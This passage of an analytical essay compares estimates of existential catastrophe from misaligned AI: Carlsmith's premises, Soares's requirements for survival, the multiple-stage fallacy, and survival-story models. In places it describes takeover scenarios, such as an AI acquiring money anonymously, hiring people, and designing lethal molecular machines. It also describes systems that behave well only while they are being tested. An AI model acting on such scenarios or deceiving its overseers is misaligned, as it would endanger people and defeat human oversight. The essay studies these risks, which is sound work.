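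He also sees how it could fail. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead. Developers can't simply train away everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want their systems to keep running and learn useful things. Soares says that hoping alignment will be easy sounds to him like "maybe my code won't have bugs". But he thinks people would fail if alignment were too hard for the time they have, even if it weren't extraordinarily hard. Part of this dispute is therefore about takeoff speed.

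David Wallace had another reason for optimism. He suspected that people who learn how to build such systems will come to understand the systems' goals in the process. Engineering usually works this way, but machine learning has been an exception so far. Developers train networks whose inner workings they can't fully understand, and even Thorstad grants that current systems remain difficult to interpret. Wallace could still be right if APS systems require ideas that today's methods don't supply, which would fit his 10% estimate for timelines.

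### Doing without agents

Another way to avoid catastrophe is to get the benefits of advanced AI without building APS systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, called his version "comprehensive AI services". In his picture, many specialised systems perform bounded tasks, including developing better AI, and people combine them as needed. No single system has to pursue long-term objectives of its own.

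Carlsmith connects this proposal with systems he calls "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. Their planning would be too brittle or too narrow to respond to opportunities for power. A squirrel stores nuts for the winter without considering other ways to survive it, and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, executes clever plans that wouldn't work in other settings. Carlsmith doesn't worry that image classifiers will seek power, and more systems than he expects might turn out to be like them.

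Soares doubts that such systems could do the hardest and most useful work. Suppose engineers want to design a molecular factory and train a network to predict how proteins move, scoring it on its average error over every atom. Most of the network's effort will go to atoms in the middle of a large enzyme, even though the design depends on a few at the binding site. Something has to direct the effort towards what matters for the result, and Soares counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective. He agrees, though, that if such systems could produce this technology, using them would be the best way to save the world that anyone currently knows of.

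Carlsmith suggested using two AI systems. The first would produce designs in a single pass, aiming only for a high score from the second, which would predict whether the designs would work. Neither would be optimising for control of the world. Soares replied that a system able to produce working designs of this kind is already close to dangerous, and that giving it such a limited goal would require solving the hard part of alignment.

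Narrow systems working together might also behave like an agent. Garfinkel points out that no single person built the International Space Station, and he expects automated engineering to be similarly spread across many parts. He is more optimistic in that case, partly because keeping humans involved looks more useful if the danger comes from how the parts interact. Carlsmith agrees but warns that people could end up with both opaque networks and an institution nobody understands.

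Events since 2021 have weakened the non-agentic route. Garfinkel doubted that some kinds of network could ever learn to plan, and said the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better with more "time to think". OpenAI released such a model in 2024. Models like this make it much harder to argue that networks can't learn to plan, but they don't prove that planning emerges without training for it, because companies train them to reason at length.

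People have also shown that they want agents. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026), an essay by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI agents that run social media accounts and talk to one another. Most such agents fall well short of APS systems, so their spread is mainly evidence about incentives. With Carlsmith's original numbers, raising the incentives premise to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%, if nothing else changed. The same change would double the total for a reviewer who gave that premise 50%.

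Drexler's emphasis has also changed. According to *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026), Drexler now describes AI as an ecology and asks what institutions people need to direct it. That idea can still hold once agents arrive, but it relies on institutions to keep many systems in check.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known current version of the low-risk view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods have to become products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before those products have much effect. This gives people many chances to intervene.

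Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case is mainly that people can control AI without aligning it. They say in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this doesn't seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue in the essay that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, and that a machine that took instructions too literally would fail in those settings.

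Such tests should catch Russell's cancer machine, but they might miss a system that behaves well because it is being tested. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, rejects the claims that control without alignment is enough, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

New models don't easily settle this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so they told readers not to move towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or away from it because of the next breakthrough. They say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. That judgement could be out of date within a year, so it deserves checking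 more often than the rest of their argument.

They are expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, makes the related complaint that people who write about AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that dissolves human institutions. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, attributes the original essay's continuing popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is wrong.

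### Are these separate safeguards?

Several of these reasons for a low estimate seem to come from one belief, that AI will resemble ordinary engineered technology. Ordinary products don't fail in ways wildly unlike their purpose, engineers usually understand what they build, and tools don't have plans of their own. If the reasons do share that belief, they may all be right or all be wrong together.

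Suppose three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. Now suppose their reliability depends on whether a certain belief is true, and that it has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time, and if it is false, each fails 90% of the time. Each still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now about 18%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this about their own view, which they call a "tight bundle". They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly.

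Thorstad is an exception to this pattern, because his argument about moral understanding is strongest if advanced AI is a sophisticated mind that learns values roughly as people do, while Drexler's argument about AI services is strongest if it isn't. Someone unsure which kind of AI will arrive can take some comfort from both arguments.

Most of the grounds share a narrower assumption, that good behaviour during training and testing is a reliable sign of good behaviour later. Garfinkel relies on it when he expects people to notice and penalise the early steps towards conquest, Carlsmith for the hope that systems just do what people train them to do, and Thorstad when he takes a model's moral answers as reassurance. A system that behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly would undermine all three arguments. It would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's early tests, although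 outside limits on what people let it do might still hold. Systems that can't plan strategically would avoid the problem, but the spread of agents has weakened that safeguard more than any other.

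## The case for high totals: survival needs many things to go right

Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, so each of his doubts lowered his estimate. Doubts raise the estimates of the most pessimistic writers, who ask what would have to happen for people to survive. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% within our lifetimes. He thinks survival is a narrow target, though people had kept telling him that he seemed to think this of catastrophe.

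An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things all to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several things can cause it. If survival is conjunctive, then ruin is disjunctive, because a single failure can cause it.

### Soares's requirements

Soares thinks the world situation, the technical work and the conduct of the organisation that builds the first AGI all have to go well. He divides each into smaller requirements and doesn't claim the list is complete.

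For the world situation, he requires that:

- some way of using an early AGI, one that people could realistically align, would prevent the world's destruction
- a leading organisation knows of such a strategy and accepts it
- at least one leading organisation has time to build an AGI, align it and deploy it, which probably means that it has no rivals for several years or that all its rivals are cautious and friendly
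- no government flails around in ways that stop it

For the technical work:

- people work on alignment, and their work is central to how developers build and deploy AGI
- they notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it
- they approach the problems productively
- different people's work adds up, or the problems don't need many steps in sequence, or the researchers have a lot of time
- they do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or the world avoids deploying a misaligned one until they finish

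And inside the organisation:

- the first teams with AGI care about alignment in the right way, and don't believe, for example, that raising an AI with kindness is enough
- the bureaucracy can tell real solutions from fake ones, despite technical disagreement and immense time pressure
- staff can spot danger signs and have enough standing for others to listen
- the team doesn't split up and spread the technology to other organisations
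- nobody leaks the technology
- nobody leaks the earlier insights either, since a bigger lead could mean having three years to solve alignment instead of six months

Soares gave no probabilities for these fifteen requirements. If they were independent and people had a 90% chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting them all would be about 21%. At 80% each, it would be under 4%.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list assumes an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that human reasoning is weak enough to make this a safe assumption. A professional Go player last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional, which he saw as a strong hint about what to expect in science and engineering.

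Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratory, so the hint is weaker than he suggests. This matters because if people could survive a misaligned AGI, missing one of the requirements need not be fatal. Carlsmith later wrote, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the systems could take over very easily and in many different ways.

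### Competence as a common cause

Soares expected readers to object that his requirements are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities would make survival look too unlikely. He had himself warned of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by splitting it into stages. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's competence, since a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others.

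Let C be the claim that humanity soon becomes much more competent about AGI than Soares expects. Then:

P(survival) = P(C) × P(survival given C) + P(not C) × P(survival given not C)

The second product can't be negative, so the first sets a floor on the chance of survival. Soares gives a simpler version, saying that his estimate of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about competence, however many problems he lists. This is exactly right only if a competent humanity would be certain to survive. If he gave C a 5% chance, and a competent humanity had a 90% chance of meeting every requirement, the floor would be 4.5%.

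His estimate can still be over 90% because he thinks C is very unlikely. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19 and doesn't expect a shock to make people sensible. In his experience, a shock leaves the world in an even stranger state. He says competence is the one variable he already knows of that could invalidate his whole argument.

This makes the length of the list less important than it looks. Someone who accepted all fifteen requirements and the same 90% figure, but gave C a 50% chance, would have to put survival at 45% or more. Soares's total also requires the second product to be small, so people must have almost no chance of surviving without becoming much more competent.

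He allows for other ways to survive. People might avoid the alignment problem, for example by making accurate digital copies of human brains before anyone builds AGI. That possibility sets another minimum for the chance of survival, though he thinks it is low. People might also succeed against the odds, or his whole model might be wrong.

### Does uncertainty favour survival?

The chance that the whole model is wrong deserves more weight than Soares's short mention gives it. Bensinger discusses the problem in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which includes an exchange between Aryeh Englander and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty doesn't make a good outcome more likely when achieving it requires precision. If an engineer has a theory that a rocket will explode, their limited understanding of rockets shouldn't make them more hopeful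 about a safe landing.

Englander accepted this for uncertainty within Yudkowsky's picture of the problem. But someone can also doubt the picture itself, and most alternatives imply much lower risk. Yudkowsky replied that every hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty. If their presence always made him more hopeful, he could never notice that a situation was hopeless.

That is a good reason to give some optimists little weight, but Englander's point still limits how high the estimate can go. Suppose someone gives Yudkowsky's picture a 90% chance of being right, and puts the risk of ruin at 99% if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. Their total is about 90%. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Yudkowsky told a newspaper columnist that their chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% if the picture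 is wrong would need to be more than 99% sure of the picture to reach a figure like that, even if the picture made ruin certain.

Bensinger doesn't claim that disjunctive ruin proves the risk is high. He notes that NASA's launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once. But NASA had practice, and its engineers could learn from rockets that blew up. How far the comparison applies to AI depends on whether developers can learn from failures in the same way.

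### Soares's shorter estimate

Soares had reached a high total in 2021 without the long list. Using the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, he gave probabilities of 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe, which multiply to 77%.

Of the remaining 23%, 15 points come from APS systems not being possible by 2070, and about four points come from each of the other premises being false. So most of his hope came from the chance of having more time than he expected, as he said in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If APS systems are possible by 2070, his numbers imply a risk of about 90%.

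He also tried Carlsmith's six premises with off-the-cuff figures and got about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had set his later conditional probabilities too low. He thought even 77% was too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't fit the premises, such as the accidental release of a system nobody wanted to deploy. His later figure of over 90% may therefore reflect little change of mind, especially since it covers our lifetimes instead of stopping at 2070.

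A few background beliefs help explain the two 95% figures. Soares expects that an AI would mostly need high-quality thinking to gain a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical tasks, including synthesising molecules. Living cells already contain ribosomes, tiny machines that assemble proteins, so he thinks a system that understood protein folding well enough could design molecular machines that kill everyone.

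He thinks people have the harder task. They need what he calls a "pivotal action", one that prevents any other AI from destroying the world, without wrecking the future themselves. A system that doesn't care about humanity can choose from a much wider range of cruder and more destructive actions.

Soares also believes that a mind's abilities increase in jumps as its thinking improves. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Completing 90% of the design of a molecular machine doesn't produce a machine with 90% of the effect.

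Carlsmith found the example of the software engineers more persuasive than that of the molecular machine. He pointed out that the first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, an AI that could almost build advanced molecular machines might do some impressive things before it could build them. Soares agreed that it would, but said that completing most of a pivotal action wouldn't save most of the world.

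Because Soares expects progress to come in jumps, he doesn't expect many large warning shots. He thinks an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so people would survive few failures on that scale. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and considered raising his own probability of disempowerment if damage gets that high. Someone who expects smoother progress has much less reason to accept Soares's last 95%.

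### Asking how people could reach safety

Eli Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. Players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they feel fairly confident of winning. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask which situations would make an AI catastrophe very unlikely from then on, and how likely people are to reach one. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, use safe systems that aren't APS systems to stop others from building dangerous ones, and get a great deal of alignment research done in the meantime.

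He thought this question would lead people to higher estimates, partly because it makes them consider how many developers there might be. Carlsmith's premises can lead a reader to picture one group of AI systems and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But people are safe only if no developer ever deploys a system that does. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. People also avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident, but a high figure may be right if every new developer adds another chance of failure.

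The chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe add up to 100%, so asking about one instead of the other doesn't change the right answer. Lifland's claim is about which question people answer more accurately. Carlsmith replied that a good future is too broad a target, since people could also misuse aligned AI, die in an unrelated disaster or end up with a mediocre future. But he agreed that his report could have said more about the need for a situation where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

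Lifland's total of 30% is much closer to Carlsmith's revised estimate than to Soares's. He took seriously the many ways things could go wrong, but he also thought people had a fair chance of avoiding them.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. By superintelligence they mean a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They don't firmly forecast when it will arrive, so their thesis is better compared with the 90% that Soares's earlier numbers imply once APS systems are possible than with his 77% total.

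As Kraus describes the argument, engineers "grow" an AI by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and training it to succeed also trains it to want things, though not necessarily the things its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling it to the hardest parts of other kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe may appear only after launch, and a nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond. A computer's defences have to hold against an intelligent opponent, which with a superintelligence could be the very system engineers are trying to make safe.

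In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier focuses on the book's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt. She argues that this makes sense only if there is a radical break between the systems people can study and the first one able to defeat them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people can learn from earlier systems and get more than one try. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

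Yudkowsky has said that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He has a point, because there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, however gradually AI abilities develop. If that system is deceptive in the way Carlsmith fears, tests on a slightly weaker one may reveal very little about what this one will do.

But slower progress would still help people in other ways. Weaker systems might attempt a takeover too early and get caught, and researchers could use them to monitor their successors or to help with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are correct, so they couldn't rely on an AI's suggestions. Kraus thinks this goes too far, since systems that aren't yet dangerous might still produce useful ideas. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's online statement of the same case, said that even three years of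 working with near-human AGI would make the chance of a takeover far harder to judge. Collier's objection is therefore compatible with a high estimate, but it seriously weakens the case for near-certainty.

### When partial successes add up

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares gave an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he said weren't his own, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. The main objection to a long list of requirements is that doing well on some can make up for doing badly on others.

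Carlsmith answered that people might not need all three conditions to survive. For instance, researchers with less than 20 years could still solve the problem if it were easy. If the three conditions were independent and any two were enough, the chance of survival would be 67.5%. Both calculations use the same probabilities for the conditions, so the results differ only because of how many conditions must hold.

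Soares partly conceded this in his 2022 post. He wrote that some of his requirements trade off against one another, and that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good conduct inside the organisation or for global coordination. He called the list a toy model but still believed that many separate things have to go right.

*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, which Alex Lintz wrote after discussing the model with Soares, makes these trade-offs explicit. Lintz imagines that survival takes 100 points, earned from technical alignment, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. The points might come in roughly equal shares, or 90 might come from one source and 5 from each of the others. People need at least a little of each, because even an easy solution is useless if developers don't adopt it.

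Two of Lintz's stories show how this could work. Both begin with a few companies that cooperate and have a secure lead. In one, a year after the companies first become able to deploy AGI, OpenAI finds a solution that outsiders can check, and people survive. In the other, there is still no solution after two years, and China copies a company's model and takes the risk of deploying it. Cooperation gives researchers more time in both stories, and survival depends on whether they find a solution soon enough.

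William MacAskill, a philosopher who had criticised the 2025 book, thinks many partial measures could add up in this way. In a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he gave 1–40% as an example of a takeover risk that is high but not extremely high. He recommended pursuing many technical and political measures at once, including some to slow AI self-improvement, and asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work would not be enough. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that it would be, and added that MacAskill's "easier wins" probably wouldn't bring the risk below 50%.

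According to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, MacAskill is more optimistic about what happens if companies aren't thoughtful and competent, and doesn't assume that they will be. That challenges Soares's view that survival is very unlikely without much greater competence. If MacAskill is right, greater competence would still help, but a lack of it wouldn't justify putting the risk above 90%.

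Yudkowsky and Soares do accept one very large substitute for the missing technical solution, a halt to all work that could lead to superintelligence. They want governments to impose this halt, which would help for as long as it lasted, and *The Problem* says that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky had been much less hopeful about this in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, where he said that the problem was a technical one given any remotely plausible level of coordination. He and MacAskill disagree about whether anything short of a global halt could provide enough time.

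## Does splitting a catastrophe into stages bias the estimate?

Splitting an outcome into stages tends to make it look improbable. Carlsmith split catastrophe into stages and found it unlikely, while Soares split survival into requirements and found survival unlikely. Yudkowsky argues that this is often a mistake. About a decade ago he named it the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each one a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number.

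His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the election-forecasting website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump's campaign and gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of getting through each stage gives a 1.6% chance of getting through all six, which rounds to Silver's figure. A month later he raised his estimate to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

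Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but Silver didn't blame luck. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes him admitting in May 2016, "We made a big mistake". Grindley also says that Silver hadn't relied on the numbers when he dismissed Trump. Trump was already in first place in July 2015, as Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out. Someone that sceptical of Trump might have given him a low chance without using any stages, so the case is weak evidence that splitting lowers estimates in general.

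It still illustrates what can go wrong. If Trump had even odds at every stage, he would have had only a 12.5% chance of the nomination after getting through the first three. But getting that far would have been strong evidence that Silver had misjudged the race, so Trump's odds at the remaining stages should have been much better than even.

According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky breaks the fallacy into three faults. Forecasters overlook other ways for the event to happen, they avoid extreme probabilities, and they don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume that the earlier stages have happened.

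### Overlooking other routes

As Carlsmith said of his 5%, the product of a chain of premises is only a lower bound if catastrophe could happen with one of them false. Where the premises together guarantee the catastrophe, as his do, the full risk is:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) ÷ P(all premises true given catastrophe)

The total risk equals the chain's estimate divided by the share of the risk that comes from scenarios that pass through every stage. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for other scenarios, which implies a share of roughly 70% to 85%.

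In a later discussion with readers, he explained why he didn't add more. High-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe occur in almost any scenario where misaligned AI takes power, and the timelines premise is easy to satisfy. That leaves incentives and alignment difficulty as the premises most likely to be false in a world where catastrophe still happens. He doubted that cases where one of them was false made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his 5% would become 10%.

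Kokotajlo's review puts the total risk at 65%, but his probabilities for the stages multiply to 44%. About a third of his risk would therefore have to come from routes outside the chain, which his own numbers make hard to believe. If Carlsmith is right about which premises can be false, the extra 21 points must come from futures where APS systems are possible but either incentives are weak or alignment isn't especially hard. Kokotajlo's answers give those futures a probability of 25%, so catastrophe would have to follow in about 86% of them, slightly more than the 84% his answers imply for futures where incentives are strong and alignment is hard.

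He presumably thought that easier alignment would reduce the risk. Unless his 65% also counted other kinds of catastrophe, most of the gap probably arose because the probabilities he gave for individual premises were too low to match his overall view.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster splits it into ten stages. The stages need an average probability of about 99% for their product to be 90%. A forecaster who won't go above 95% for any stage, because it sounds arrogant, will get 60% at most. Adding more stages lowers the estimate further, even though the event is the same.

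Carlsmith warned in his report that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises will generally push the total down. He made a three-premise version partly to check for this bias. It gives 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for existential catastrophe given the first two. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from his six premises.

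The shorter chain should give the higher total, because it drops the requirement for strong incentives, but the difference is small enough for rounding to explain. A more serious problem is that Carlsmith already knew the answer to the longer version. He had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, and he said the exercise probably did little to reduce bias because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The agreement shows that his figures are roughly consistent, but someone starting with three premises might have reached a different total.

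### Failing to suppose the earlier stages true

AronT, a LessWrong writer, argued in 2023 that critics of splitting overemphasize the other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises up to disempowerment can be true or false in 32 combinations, but AronT thought most of the risk lay in the one where they are all true. He also argued that people underestimate how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next, and that critics pay this too little attention. He was about 75% confident that his analysis was largely right.

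One reason he gave is that the same habit of thought can shape several answers. Someone who doubts that technologies develop in sudden jumps may give low probabilities to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. When they suppose that alignment is hard, they revise that one belief but still doubt sudden jumps, and this doubt lowers their estimate for disempowerment too.

His other reason is that people usually estimate AI risk because somebody else thinks it is high. If the premises they doubted keep coming true, they should put more trust in the people who predicted them, even without understanding how those people knew. AronT compared this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. The trader should then hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, however good the reasons seem.

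How far forecasters should revise their later estimates depends on how surprising the earlier premises were. The superforecasters gave timelines 80% and incentives 90%, so they would learn little about their own judgement if both came true. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, so if that premise came true, he would have strong evidence that his picture of AI was wrong. Yet he gave disempowerment only 0.5% in that case. He could defend that estimate if his reasons for doubting disempowerment were unrelated to his reasons for expecting alignment to be easy, but otherwise it is much too low.

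AronT also converted the probabilities given by Carlsmith's reviewers to log odds and found positive correlations in 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. He told readers to put almost no weight on this figure, partly because the correlations aren't independent of one another.

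Another problem with using it to support his claim is that the correlations describe differences between people. They don't show that any of those people failed to assume the earlier premises were true. Perfect reasoners who disagreed about how fast AI will develop could produce the same correlations.

He supported the general idea with a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that gradually learn which mathematical statements to believe. If a simple process generates a series of true statements, the reasoner's confidence in the next one, supposing all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%. But the theorem only describes the limit of an endless series, so a person can't use it to work out how much to revise their confidence after three premises about AI.

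### Reasons for splitting anyway

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages is valid because the chain rule is a theorem. Critics therefore have to argue that people get those probabilities wrong or use the product to answer a different question.

Estimating the risk in one step can also mislead. A direct estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity still depends on timelines, incentives and everything else in the chain, but the forecaster may not notice how much they are assuming. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Carlsmith defended splitting by arguing that compressing an argument can hide how many assumptions it requires, and that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

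There is little direct evidence about which error is larger. AronT had often seen people claim that splitting produces low estimates in practice, but he hadn't seen good evidence for it. The superforecasters' 6% estimate on an unsplit question is consistent with that claim, but the question also differed from Carlsmith's in other ways. A proper test would give similar forecasters the same question with and without stages, about events that will resolve soon enough to check the answers.

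The opposite error makes disaster look too likely. One way to make it is to list many routes to disaster and overestimate the chance of each. Suppose there are ten routes, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1% chance. The total risk is 10%. A forecaster who feels that 1% is too confident and says 4% for each will get 40%.

Another version lists many requirements for survival, as Soares did. Harms gives an example in which humanity has to survive artificial superintelligence in every year of a century. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. If they say the same for every year, they get a 63% chance that humanity doesn't last the century. But survival in 2092 should count as evidence about 2093, and 99% may be much too low for a world that has already lasted that long.

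The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the forecaster divides into stages. Someone who answers 50% to every question would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises, but a 99.997% chance of ruin from Soares's fifteen requirements if missing any one requirement led to ruin.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A recent dispute about the fallacy began when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. In his reply, Harms quotes the five stages behind this figure. Each stage is a way humanity could escape, with a probability conditional on the earlier ways having failed.

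| Way to escape | Chance it works | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he was explicitly supposing that the earlier stages had failed, and still thought people had a reasonable chance of solving alignment if ordinary training didn't produce it. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, in which Trump would have been very likely to get through every stage if he got through the first three.

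Harms replied that forecasters can say they are assuming the earlier stages have happened without actually doing so. His best evidence was a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by how uncertain such claims usually are. A forecaster at the fourth stage is imagining a specific world where ordinary training and every better method have failed, and general uncertainty about the future is a poor guide to what happens there.

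The alignment stages show that this can triple the estimate. Together, the two figures of 70% imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds by one means or the other. Someone who treated alignment as a single question might give a much lower figure. If they gave it 70% and kept the other answers, the total would be 8.6%. Someone else might keep all five stages but think that the failure of ordinary training would be a bad sign for the better methods, and that systems able to defeat those methods would also be harder to catch. If they lowered the third and fourth answers to 40% each, the total would be 7.8%.

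Harms also thought the list left out several routes to disaster. Even if nearly all superintelligent systems were aligned, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might also gradually lose control as they compete with AI or give things up to keep pace with it. Harms mentioned deliberate misuse too, but Bentham's Bulldog had given that a separate 8%, so the 2.6% estimate did not cover all the danger from AI.

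These criticisms of the 2.6% estimate are fair, but correcting for them would not bring it close to Yudkowsky's figure. To reach a 90% risk with the same five stages, each way to escape would need an average chance of failure of about 98%. Correcting for a reluctance to use extreme numbers would not raise 30% to 98%. Harms disagrees about the stages themselves. He thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm when they go wrong. Bentham's Bulldog expects training to produce systems we like. If Harms is right, the estimate is far too low whether or not it is split into stages.

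Even at his own estimate, Bentham's Bulldog called the risk insane. He thought it was larger than his readers' risk of dying in a car accident, and he encouraged many of them to work on alignment.

### Survival stories

A list of ways to escape is also the basis of a more systematic method. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

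- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, in which extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying humanity

They call this a Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and disaster happens only if something gets through all of them. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate the method with several imaginary forecasters, whose estimates of the chance that each story succeeds are shown below.

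| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%, if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk below 5%. They argue that every survival story faces serious difficulties, so an optimist has to explain which one will save humanity, not just criticize stories of destruction.

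Asking about survival stories instead of premises can change the total in two ways, neither of which reflects evidence about AI. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 6.25% from four survival stories but 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, only because there are fewer numbers to multiply. The questions also draw attention to the weaknesses of each escape route, which may lead people to rate each one as less likely to work. The totals also cover different periods, since Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. Over the longer period, a technical plateau would have to last for millennia, which seems unlikely.

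Marco Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025), a response to an earlier version of the paper, argues that someone with no view about the layers should put the risk higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, they might share weaknesses. If all four layers have the same unknown chance of failing, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance that all four fail is 20%. It would be 6.25% if each layer independently had a 50% chance of failing.

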